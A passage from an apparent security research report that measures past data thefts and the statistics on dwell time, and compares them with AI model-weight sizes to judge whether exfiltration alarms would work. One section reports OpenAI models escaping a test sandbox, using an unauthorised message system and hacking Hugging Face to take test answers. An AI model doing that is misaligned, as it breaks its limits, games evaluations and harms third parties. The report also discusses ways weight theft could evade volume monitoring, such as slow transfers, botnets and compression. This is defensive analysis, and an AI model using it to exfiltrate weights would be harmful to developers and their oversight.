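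It is also unclear how much the interruption saved. A one-gigabit line can carry 37 gigabytes in five minutes, so the group must have been copying slowly, choosing its projects as it went or trying to take far more. A thief with the same access who kept quiet might well have finished. Missing the last 10% did little to protect Bing's code, since most of a program's source code can be read without the rest, but the same interruption would have ruined a theft of model weights.

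The number of projects copied might have been a better sign of the theft than the number of bytes. One account copying code from 250 projects is unusual even at a company of Microsoft's size, just as 9,000 database queries were unusual at Equifax. The searches that Microsoft published to help customers find the group also look for unusual behaviour. They cover logins from rented servers, logins from two countries within minutes of each other, and users who repeatedly search for sensitive documents.

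### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The Cyber Safety Review Board heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some known victims declined. It also studied several groups with similar methods, because researchers could not always tell their attacks apart. Some of its findings are therefore not about Lapsus$.

Physical security keys and similar hardware-based logins resisted the attacks best. Codes sent by text message gave poor protection because the attackers could take over a victim's phone number. Organisations were also especially resilient if they had good network intrusion detection, including quick detection of suspicious account activity, or if they had practised their response and had a separate way to communicate. The separate channel mattered because Lapsus$ joined its victims' crisis calls and read their messages,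 and an alert about a large download would be less useful if the thief could listen to the team discussing it.

Expensive security software on employees' computers did little to stop attackers who tricked the employees. *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (Joyce, 2023), an account by a member of the Board, also stresses that the techniques were cheap and familiar. The Board does not count how many victims had each defence, so its ranking of defences reflects what the interviewees thought had helped them.

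Several victims lacked basic information about their own systems. Some did not have an up-to-date list of their machines and could not tell which ones they could safely shut down. Before January 2022, one company could not see what was on its devices or how far to trust them. The attackers deleted another company's detection software from its cloud. The Board recommended collecting logs in one place and searching them for anomalies. Victims told the Board about improvements in detection, such as spotting stolen chat sessions and installing backup monitoring software, but none described a threshold on the volume of outgoing data.

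The Board warns that its list of stolen volumes combines press reports, the attackers' claims and disclosures by victims, but many entries are worded as established facts. One is the theft of more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) from a telephone company. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take two and a half years, and Lapsus$ was active under that name for little more than a year. Another entry is the theft of 50 terabytes from a government agency outside the United States, which would take nearly five days over the same line. That is possible, but the attackers also deleted the data, so the figure may describe how much they deleted rather than how much they copied.

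Smaller entries on the list are more believable. They include 70 gigabytes of code and documents from the software company Globant, which the group published, and 750 gigabytes from the game maker Electronic Arts in 2021. Krebs on Security puts the Electronic Arts theft at 780 gigabytes and reports that the researcher Allison Nixon linked it to a Lapsus$ member through a Telegram account number.

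### The arrests and the British court case

On 24 March 2022, days after the Microsoft leak, City of London Police announced the arrest of seven people aged 16 to 21, whom they released while the investigation continued. On 29 March Lapsus$ declared itself "back from vacation" and showed off more stolen data. Police charged two teenagers on 1 April.

One of them was Arion Kurtaj, whom ISACA's *Who is Lapsus$?* describes as a core member. He leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail, according to Lanterman (2023). In 2023 a court found that Kurtaj, then 18 and from Oxford, had belonged to the group. Because he was unfit to stand trial, the court ruled only on what he had done and did not convict him of a crime. It sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. The FBI last saw the group active in September 2022 and thought the arrests had probably caused its decline.

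### How a theft of weights would differ

None of the three companies published a transfer window, so the speed of these thefts can only be estimated from more general evidence. In *The Original APT*, an executive at one target told Krebs on Security that the group thought about what it could get from two or three accounts in the next six hours. Stolen logins stop working quickly, often because the real employee needs the account. Taking Samsung's 190 gigabytes in six hours would require 70 megabits per second, similar to the rates in the Capita and Genea thefts, and taking the terabyte that Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen from Nvidia would require 370 megabits per second.

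Monitoring the volume of data copied makes it much easier to catch a thief in such a hurry than a patient spy. If somebody copied a one-terabyte model over a VPN in six hours, an alarm set at 50 gigabytes per account would go off after 18 minutes, when 95% of the model had yet to be copied. The same alarm would have missed the theft of 37 gigabytes from Microsoft. It could therefore protect an AI company's weights from a group like Lapsus$ but leave the company's source code exposed.

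Access to weights is also easier to restrict than access to source code. In a comment under *The Original APT*, a software developer objected that tight control over code would make the job impossible, because developers must search the whole company's code for uses of a faulty function before removing it. Another reader replied that each department could search its own code, though this would take longer. Both points are fair, and many companies will prefer the faster way of letting developers search everything. Tight control over weights would interfere much less with an AI company's work, and the company could block downloads to home computers as well as copying to portable drives.

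## Incident-response statistics on dwell time and speed of theft

The thefts described so far are famous, large or unusually well documented, so they cannot show how long an ordinary theft takes. Firms that investigate intrusions handle hundreds a year, and several publish annual statistics. These statistics are the best evidence on how quickly thieves work and how long they stay, but they contain almost nothing on how much data they take.

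### How the firms build their data sets

Investigators use logs and files to work out when the intruder got in, when data left and when somebody noticed. Their firm then pools the dates from all its cases and usually reports the median time between these events, the value that half the cases fall below. For Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company's analysts recorded each investigation in 52 fields, asked the lead investigator about anything unclear, and set aside the cases they still could not clarify. Setting those cases aside probably makes intrusions look shorter, because the oldest records disappear first. Some of the victims' firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for 24 hours.

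A company appears in the data only if it learned of the intrusion and the incident-response firm then worked on the case. This leaves out victims that never noticed, dealt with the problem themselves or could not afford help.

Firms can therefore report quite different figures for the same year. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws overtook stolen passwords. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives nearly the same share, 32%. In Sophos's cases, where 84% of the victims had fewer than 1,000 employees, the share was only 16%, and weak or stolen logins accounted for 67%. The firms also define their categories differently, so differences between their clients may not explain the whole gap.

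All of these firms sell security products or services, which probably affects their choice of emphasis more than their measurements. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), a summary of the company's annual findings, has "Attacks Now 4x Faster" in its title. That figure applies only to the fastest quarter of cases, and the summary omits the median, which was two days.

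### Dwell time and time to theft in the 2026 reports

Verizon's sample is by far the largest. It covers 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches (Sivesind 2026, *Verizon DBIR 2026*). The data come from many contributors and cover November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security 2026, *Verizon DBIR*). Verizon's headline findings concern how intruders get in, so the three other firms are more useful on timing.

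Palo Alto Networks' full *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on cases from October 2024 to September 2025. About 65% of the victims had their headquarters in the United States, and the company warns that its sample leans towards larger organisations with more mature security. Mandiant gives the size of its 2025 sample in hours of investigation instead of cases. A dash in the table means that the figure is not among the firm's headline numbers.

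| Firm | Sample | Median dwell time | Typical time from entry to theft | Fastest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours | 14 days | – | – |
| Palo Alto Networks | Over 750 cases | – | 2 days | Within 72 minutes |
| Sophos | 661 cases | 3 days | 3.3 days | – |

Mandiant's dwell time is nearly five times as long as Sophos's, probably in large part because their clients differ. Mandiant investigates many espionage cases, while 69% of Sophos's cases came from customers who already paid it to monitor their systems. The median dwell time was two days for those customers and five for victims who called Sophos in after an incident. Sophos, which sells the monitoring, presents this gap as evidence that it works. Monitoring may well help, but companies that pay for it may also be better prepared in other ways.

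These statistics measure the time from an intruder's entry to the start of the theft, regardless of how much is stolen. If the intruder starts copying after an hour, the recorded time is one hour, whether they are copying one file of passwords or a terabyte of data. The statistics therefore show how soon a theft can begin, but not how long a large one takes to finish.

Sophos found that victims typically detected the attack only 1.87 hours after the theft, its most encouraging figure for a defender of model weights. If the 1.87 hours are counted from when the data begins to leave, a thief working at Capita's minimum rate of 90 megabits per second would have copied about 76 gigabytes before detection, or less than 8% of a one-terabyte model. A thief using the full capacity of a one-gigabit line would have copied 84%.

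But the interval may be short largely because of ransomware gangs, whose encryption reveals them soon after they copy the data. Someone who wanted only the weights would have no reason to encrypt anything. Also, 79% of the thefts took place outside business hours, when a two-hour warning may not reach anyone who can act on it.

### Why the median dwell time fell

Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 146 days for 2015, 10 days for 2023, 11 for 2024 and 14 for 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). APT1, the Chinese espionage group that Mandiant described in 2013, kept its access to victims for 356 days on average, though that figure covers only one group.

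Defenders have probably become better at finding intruders, but not necessarily ten times better, because the mix of crimes has also changed. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) dates the turn to ransomware among many profit-seeking intruders to 2018. A gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself, and its dwell time ends when it does. In 44% of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

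An example shows how much this can distort the median. Suppose an investigation firm handles five quiet intrusions in one year, with dwell times of 20, 60, 150, 300 and 1,800 days. The next year it handles five more with the same dwell times, plus six ransomware cases lasting 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 days.

| Cases | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five quiet intrusions | 150 days | 466 days |
| The same five and six ransomware cases | 7 days | 215 days |

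The median falls by 95%, although nobody has become any better at catching a quiet intruder. It would also still be 7 days if the longest intrusion had lasted ten years. The mean does depend on the longest intrusion, but few intrusions last close to the mean. Nine of the eleven are shorter than the mean of 215 days, and the longest is eight times the mean.

The real figures follow the same pattern. Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days overall, compared with 122 days for espionage and 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who get hired by foreign companies, often under false identities. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access to network equipment, lasted 393 days on average.

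These differences affect where a developer should set an alarm threshold for outgoing data. A thief who spread a one-terabyte model evenly over 14 days would send 6.6 megabits per second. Over 122 days the rate would be 0.76 megabits per second, and over 393 days it would be 0.24. A developer that tuned its alarms to the overall median of 14 days would be looking for traffic nearly nine times as fast as a typical spy, with 122 days, would need.

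The recent rise in Mandiant's median dwell time from 11 to 14 days could also reflect a change in the mix of cases. Kutscher (2026), announcing the findings in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the rise to attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The executive edition of the report points instead to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. The second explanation has better support, because espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while those seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. Both could be true, but separating them would require comparing the median for each type of intrusion with the previous year's.

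### The missing figures on stolen volume

The most useful statistics for judging volume alarms would be the median volume stolen and the sizes of the largest thefts, but the public data on these are poor. Palo Alto Networks and Sophos report when thieves took data but not how many gigabytes. Sadayappan and colleagues describe the tools and cloud services thieves used without giving any volumes. No insurer seems to have published a widely used data set on stolen volumes.

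The firms disagree on how often ransomware gangs steal data. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected theft in 77% of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, up from 57% the year before. Sophos confirmed theft in 50% of its cases and thought it possible in another 4%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected estimates from 30% to 83% and chose 40% for its risk model. Some of these figures count only attacks that also involved encryption, which accounts for part of the spread.

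Missing records are another cause. Sophos attributes most of its uncertain cases to a lack of firewall logs, and an investigator who cannot tell whether data left cannot measure how much. Long intrusions make the problem worse because logs expire. Mandiant notes that companies typically keep them for 90 days, so by the end of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion the records of the first 300 days would be gone. The early records of a slow theft of model weights could be lost in the same way.

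Leak sites, where gangs publish stolen files, look like a way around this, because anyone can measure an archive once it is online. But they would give a skewed sample:

- Gangs usually list only victims who refused to negotiate or to finish negotiating, so companies that paid are missing.
- Some gangs invent or exaggerate thefts, or repost old ones.
- The victims listed are increasingly small companies, which probably have less data to steal.

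Sadayappan and colleagues warn against counting attacks from leak sites alone, partly because victims who pay are missing from them and some of the gangs' claims are false. They separately report that the gangs have shifted towards targeting small companies. The sites also miss many thefts. The stolen data had leaked within 19.5 days in only about half of Sophos's ransomware cases with confirmed theft.

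The six extortion cases compared earlier, from Colonial Pipeline to South Staffordshire, have a median of about 730 gigabytes stolen. This median can't replace the missing statistic, because the cases are on record only because somebody published a figure, which is more likely when a theft is large enough to interest a regulator or a newspaper. The typical theft is probably much smaller, but these sources don't show by how much.

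### Whether AI has shortened the time to theft

Palo Alto Networks argues that AI is already making attackers faster. In the fastest quarter of its cases, thieves reached the data within 285 minutes in 2024 and within 72 minutes in 2025. The share of all cases in which they did so in under an hour rose from 19% to 22%. The company also simulated an AI-assisted attack, which took 25 minutes from entry to theft.

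A fairly small number of cases could have produced the fourfold change, so it may not reflect a general acceleration. In 2024, at least 19% of thefts took less than 72 minutes, since 19% took less than an hour. In 2025 the share was 25%. It therefore rose by at most six percentage points, or about 45 cases even if all 750 involved theft. The company's cases also stop in September, so its figure for "calendar year 2025" covers nine months.

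Most of the known fall in the typical time to theft came before 2025. Palo Alto Networks' figure fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024, according to the trade publication CXO Insight ME, and was still two days in 2025. The comparison is rough because the publication describes its figures as averages, whereas the company's 2026 report uses a median.

Palo Alto Networks also does not compare attacks that used AI with attacks that did not. Its evidence of AI use consists of traces such as unusually well-commented attack scripts and ransom negotiation messages that always have the same tone. It concedes that much of the activity happens on the attackers' own computers, where it cannot see. Faster theft has other plausible causes, such as the growing role of data from online business software, which played a part in 23% of its cases, up from 18% in 2024 and 6% in 2022. A thief who logs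 in to such a service can start downloading at once.

Sophos (2025) looked for the same change and did not find it. Thieves typically took 78.83 hours to reach the data, compared with 72.98 hours in the previous edition. The earlier figure covered only three types of case, so the slight slowdown may mean nothing. But intruders tried to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts on a company's network, after a median of 3.4 hours, 70% sooner than the year before.

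Sophos's investigators could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker all year, a fake video sent over social media, which the target reported. The true number may be higher, because Sophos says it is nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email. Mandiant likewise attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures, though it did find malware that used a victim's own AI tool to search for passwords.

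Mandiant also measured an acceleration that can be explained without AI. Many criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. The median time from break-in to hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the two groups now arrange the hand-over in advance. The second group may still wait before stealing anything, so this figure does not measure the time to theft.

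None of these data sets extends beyond December 2025. Verizon acknowledges that its figures predate the latest frontier models, and the same limit applies to Sophos's doubts. Attackers using the models of 2026 may well be faster at finding a way in, locating the weights and writing the tools to copy them. The copying time still depends on the connection, and a terabyte takes two hours and 13 minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second line.

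## Thefts and leaks at AI companies

Most of the victims described so far lost personal records, documents or source code. AI companies have lost the same kinds of data, and some have lost models. There are few such cases, and some are poorly documented, but they give more direct evidence than thefts from a water company or a film studio about whether past thefts are a good guide to the theft of weights.

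### Levandowski and the self-driving car designs

Anthony Levandowski ran the Google team that built lidar, the laser sensors a self-driving car uses to map its surroundings. Around 11 December 2015, he downloaded about 14,000 files from the project's design server, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019). Three days later he moved them to his personal laptop, and on 27 January 2016 he resigned without notice.

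Waymo (2017), the company that grew out of the project, put the download at 9.7 gigabytes in its complaint against Uber, which had bought Levandowski's start-up for $680 million. Waymo alleged that Levandowski had installed special software to reach the server, attached an external drive to his work laptop for eight hours and then wiped the laptop. An old USB 2.0 drive, at the 30 megabytes per second assumed for the Sony files, could have copied 9.7 gigabytes in under six minutes, so the eight hours are a poor guide to how long the transfer took. In eight hours, the same drive could have copied 864 gigabytes, most of a one-terabyte model.

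Download size would have been a poor basis for an alarm here, because the server ran Subversion, a program that engineers routinely use to copy whole projects to their own machines. A large download by the head of the lidar team might not have looked unusual.

Waymo grew suspicious in the summer of 2016, after several sudden resignations and Uber's quick purchase of the start-up, according to Business Insider's *An email fail made Google suspect Uber was copying its self-driving car*. About six months later, a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email meant for its Uber contacts. The email included a drawing of a circuit board that looked very similar to Waymo's. Waymo sued on 23 February 2017, 440 days after the download. Waymo could still count the files and time the use of the drive, so its records had probably contained the evidence since December 2015.

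Levandowski faced 33 charges and pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a single document of weekly project updates. He also admitted downloading thousands of project files, according to the US Department of Justice, but no criminal trial tested the figure of 14,000. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

### Ding and Google's AI chips

Linwei Ding wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Ding copied the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid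 immediate detection.

The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, that would be about 200 megabytes, or 0.6 megabytes a day, which is too little for any practical volume alarm to catch. The destination would not have stood out either, because the engineer's personal account was with Google's own cloud service.

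Google monitored and logged certain transfers, including uploads to services such as Google Drive. On about 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. He also signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He did not mention the thousand files he had uploaded earlier, and Google evidently did not look for them at that point.

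Prosecutors showed at trial that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and so after he signed the statement. On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads, 587 days after the first one. The same search on 8 December would have found the uploads before Ding copied the files to his own computer.

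While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days in December to make it look as though he was there. The scans could have given Google another warning, because it had an automatic alert for any account that logged in from one place while its owner's badge opened a door somewhere else. If Ding logged in from China on those days, the scans should have triggered that alert, but the indictment doesn't mention one.

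A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. The theft went unnoticed for 19 months, although the judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

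On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree on the size of his fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

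Ding's method would be useless for stealing weights, because copying a one-terabyte model at his average pace would take more than 4,000 years. Levandowski's method would work much better, because it needs only a drive and a machine that can read the files.

### Model files that got out

Model files have leaked in at least three well-known cases, only one of which involved a break-in. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. The company's image models and source code soon spread over file-sharing networks. The models were built on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator with roughly a billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one model would take up about 4 gigabytes, too little to trigger an alarm set at 50 gigabytes.

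In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Together the four models had around 118 billion parameters, or 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The third model, known as Miqu, appeared in January 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model. The model had 70 billion parameters. The largest version posted used about five bits per parameter, for a total of about 44 gigabytes.

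Meta and Mistral had both deliberately shared these files. Monitoring on their own networks would have recorded an approved transfer, and the leak then happened over somebody else's connection. The US Navy had a similar problem when its contractor lost the submarine data. Once a supplier, customer or university has a complete copy, the owner depends on that organisation's security. Mensch said the leaked Mistral copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the file. A mark that differs for each recipient can identify who leaked a copy, but only after the copy is found.

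The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu became known because the people responsible wanted the public to have the models. Someone who quietly passed an authorised copy to a competitor or a foreign government would not have alerted the developer in this way. Such leaks may have happened, but they would not appear in the public record.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

Two OpenAI models later broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test they were taking, according to Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment with limited network access. The two models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took them from its production database.

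On 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its models as the source, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. It credited its own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis. It did not say how much data was taken, but the answers to a test are unlikely to take up much space.

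OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its models. In late May one of its teams saw an agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, using an unauthorised message system, and saw models going onto the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June concerned agents using the same system, but the staff who responded judged a real warning harmless, as happened at the British Library, and let the test continue. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). OpenAI has since called its response inadequate.

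*OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside researchers described the intrusion as noisy and stoppable. But an intruder that runs code on dozens of servers gives a defender plenty to notice even if it takes only a few megabytes of data.

Outgoing volume is also a poor way to detect theft at Hugging Face, because the company sends model files to the public all day. A thief who downloaded a customer's private model would produce traffic much like everyone else's. Outgoing volume would be a better signal at a developer that never publishes its best weights.

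### The Fireworks breaches, October 2026

Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, the company discovered a breach on 6 October 2026 in which a criminal group took account and billing information and credentials. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they moved from there into the company's development machines and gained access to invoices, data sets and "other AI-related data".

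That last phrase could cover almost anything, including models that customers had adapted for their own use, but Fireworks has not said whether any weights were among the data or how much data was involved. Some of the models it serves are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a thief would gain little by copying those. On 6 November, Fireworks told one of its customers, the software company Notion, that the intruders might have reached customer data.

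Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks in which criminals steal the keys to a company's AI accounts and run the models at its expense. These thieves can use a model without copying its weights. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and of up to $1 million at some victims before they shut the thieves out. A finance department is far more likely to notice these charges than the roughly $100 that downloading a one-terabyte model would add to the bill.

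### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is modest evidence that extortion gangs have not stolen any, because a gang would have threatened to publish the files or tried to sell them, and the public would probably have learned of either.

It is much weaker evidence about theft by states. An intelligence service would want to run a stolen model in secret, and the developer might never find out. The CIA did not know that its hacking tools had been stolen until WikiLeaks announced them. A developer that did find out would have commercial reasons to say as little as possible.

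### Model sizes beside past thefts

The table compares the sizes of three open-weight models with amounts of stolen or leaked data. Each model's size is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter in the developer's release, which is two for Llama 3.1 405B and one for the other two models.

| Files | Size | Time on a one-gigabit line |
|---|---|---|
| Levandowski's designs | 9.7 GB | 1 minute |
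| Microsoft's source code, unpacked | 37 GB | 5 minutes |
| The four leaked LLaMA models | 236 GB | 31 minutes |
| British Library | 440 GB | 59 minutes |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (2025)** | 671 GB | 1.5 hours |
| **Llama 3.1 405B (2024)** | 810 GB | 1.8 hours |
| Capita | 973 GB | 2.2 hours |
| **Kimi K2 (2025)** | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| South Staffordshire | 4.1 TB | 9 hours |
| APT1's largest theft | 6.5 TB | 14 hours |

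Thieves have therefore moved amounts of data as large as these models. The best closed models are probably bigger, since Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". But a model of four or five terabytes would still be smaller than APT1's largest theft.

The older cases are a worse guide to how visible such a transfer would be. Capita's intruder took files from all over the company, and Capita spent well over a year establishing whose data they contained. A developer knows in advance which files are its weights, where they are and how big they are, so it can count every read of them and set a limit just for the machines that store them. It also has few reasons to send them outside, mainly to move a model to another data centre, to a cloud company that hosts it or to a customer with permission to run it. The developer can schedule each of these transfers and have a second person approve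 it. Greenblatt's upload limit depends on this difference between weights and the text a model sends out.

Compression can make a model smaller than the table suggests. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small language model about sixteenfold with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. At that ratio, a one-terabyte model would take up about 63 gigabytes.

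The attackers would probably be more capable too. Many thieves in the earlier cases, including Lapsus$, relied on stolen passwords and familiar methods. Frontier weights are valuable enough to interest intelligence services, which can buy newly discovered software flaws, recruit an employee and wait. OpenAI's models found a new flaw during a test, with no human directing them to attack Hugging Face. A thief could use similar models to look for several ways around an upload limit at once.

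## How reliable reported data volumes are

Comparing past thefts with model sizes is useful only if the reported volumes are roughly right. Sellers have reason to exaggerate to get a higher price, and gangs to look formidable, while victims often have no record of how much data was taken. The ten petabytes (10,000 terabytes) that someone claims to have stolen from a Chinese supercomputing centre would be more than 1,500 times APT1's largest theft. The only other figure as large is in the Cyber Safety Review Board's list, in a doubtful entry about a telephone company.

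### Ten petabytes from Tianjin

The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin runs large simulations for universities, companies and defence institutes. SpyCloud, a company that collects stolen data to warn its owners, reports in its *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) that a seller offered the centre's data on a criminal forum on 4 February 2026. Two days later an account named FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, published by CNN that April, brought the claim to a wide audience. The alleged thief said the extraction took about six months.

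Ten petabytes in six months is 55 terabytes a day, or about 5 gigabits per second without a pause. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte AI model would take 26 minutes. The transfer is physically possible, since a national computing centre could well have a ten-gigabit connection. But the rate is about 2,500 times that of APT1's largest theft, and would be much harder to overlook.

The samples are good evidence of a break-in. Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, found reports, handbooks, radar test data and weapons simulations in them, along with user credentials and screenshots of the centre's directories. One document, a 2025 test report on bunker-busting ammunition, had a ten-year secrecy marking. SpyCloud found a manual for the centre's computing cluster and a folder on stealth aircraft design. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne,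 told CNN that the files were "exactly what I would expect to see" from such a centre, and that their variety matched its range of customers.

The samples are almost no evidence of the claimed volume. NetAskari, in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, puts them at "a few GB". If that means five gigabytes, they are one part in two million of the claimed total and would have taken eight seconds to copy at the claimed rate. The seller also chose which files to show. Letting a sceptic pick files at random from a complete list would be a far better test, because a seller who had only 1% of the files would fail nearly every request.

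Hofer's first post left open whether the seller was exaggerating to raise the price. He thought somebody would eventually have noticed a constant transfer of this size, and suspected help from an insider. He then reached someone on Telegram who claimed to be the thief. In *NSCC hack* (NetAskari), Hofer relays that person's account of entering through the centre's remote-access system and using a botnet, a network of machines under the thief's control, to extract and store the data piece by piece. Hofer also saw screenshots of the botnet's storage, which showed roughly the claimed amount. He leaned towards believing the story but called the screenshots "not irrefutable proof". CNN could not verify the account either.

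Cary told CNN that spreading a transfer over many machines makes it less noticeable than sending everything to one place. This works against an alarm that measures traffic to each destination separately. With 10,000 machines, each would receive only 5.5 gigabytes a day. But the centre would still send out 55 terabytes a day, and the number of destinations would not affect an alarm on total outgoing traffic.

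The botnet would also need room for the data. Ten thousand machines would each have to hold a terabyte, which is the whole disk of a high-end laptop. If the thief could use only 100 gigabytes per machine without the owner noticing, the botnet would need 100,000 machines, and more if it kept spare copies. Renting storage instead would cost roughly $43,000 a month for the slowest kind and $150,000 for faster storage, according to an estimate by vx-underground, a malware archive, reported in PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026). That is a lot for a collection whose asking price was in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

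Seven weeks after the public offer, the alleged thief also told Hofer that the botnet still had access to the centre and could download damaged files again. Either the centre had not cut off that access, or this part of the story is false.

The conflicting prices are a weaker reason for doubt than they seem. SpyCloud reports that the seller wanted ten units of the cryptocurrency Monero, "approximately $320", for everything. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, an article on an aviation site, treats the gap between this price and the later ones as a reason for scepticism. But $320 looks like the price of one Monero, and ten would have cost about $3,000. Hofer reports that $3,000 bought only a look at the list of files, which fits CNN's account of a cheap preview and an expensive full set.

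Fliegerfaust is more persuasive about the missing evidence. Nobody has published traffic records, a list of the files or any other technical trace of ten petabytes leaving the centre. The centre advertises "petabyte-level" storage, so the thief may be claiming to have taken most of what the centre held. On 10 April the centre's page of public notices didn't mention a breach, but its newest entry was from 2023, so the omission is little evidence against one. Nobody appears to have officially confirmed or denied the breach since then, or released a larger sample. The break-in is probably real, but the ten-petabyte figure is too poorly supported to use in estimating how much a thief can take unnoticed.

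News outlets have already made the claim firmer in repeating it. CNN wrote that the centre served more than 6,000 clients. Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* calls the incident unverified, but describes these clients as 6,000 entities whose data was stolen. SOFX, a site for the special-operations community, reported the whole theft as fact in *FlamingChina Spent Six Months Inside China’s Military Supercomputer Before Anyone Noticed* (2026).

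### The FBI, the Shanghai police and Discord

In September 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters said it had taken two to three terabytes of data from the FBI, covering nearly every agent and many job applicants. *ShinyHunters Taunts FBI With Claimed 3TB Data Theft Of Agent Records* (Leong, 2026) reports that the group gave the news site 404 Media a file on about 5,000 staff, and that 404 Media matched part of it to current employees, including senior ones. The FBI said it was investigating, and a week later it vowed to go after the hackers (McLaughlin, 2026, *FBI hunting the hackers who stole its employees' sensitive data*).

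There is therefore good evidence of the theft, but the group is the only source for the volume. At the kilobyte per person assumed earlier, the file on 5,000 staff would be 5 megabytes, and three terabytes would be 600,000 times as much. Scanned documents could account for the difference. The group gave a range, which appears in the headline of Washenko (2026), *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have 2-3TB of sensitive information about FBI employees*, but Leong's headline gives only the upper end.

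The group dismissed the idea of a ransom, according to Tech Times UK's *FBI Hack Exposed Agents' Home Addresses And Family Details* (2026), so money was apparently not the aim. On 28 September it announced that it would not publish the data and called the incident a "marketing campaign", DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ShinyHunters says it won’t publish FBI data*. A gang seeking publicity has as much reason to exaggerate the amount it stole as one selling files. Unless the group decides to publish the data after all, nobody outside it will be able to measure the archive.

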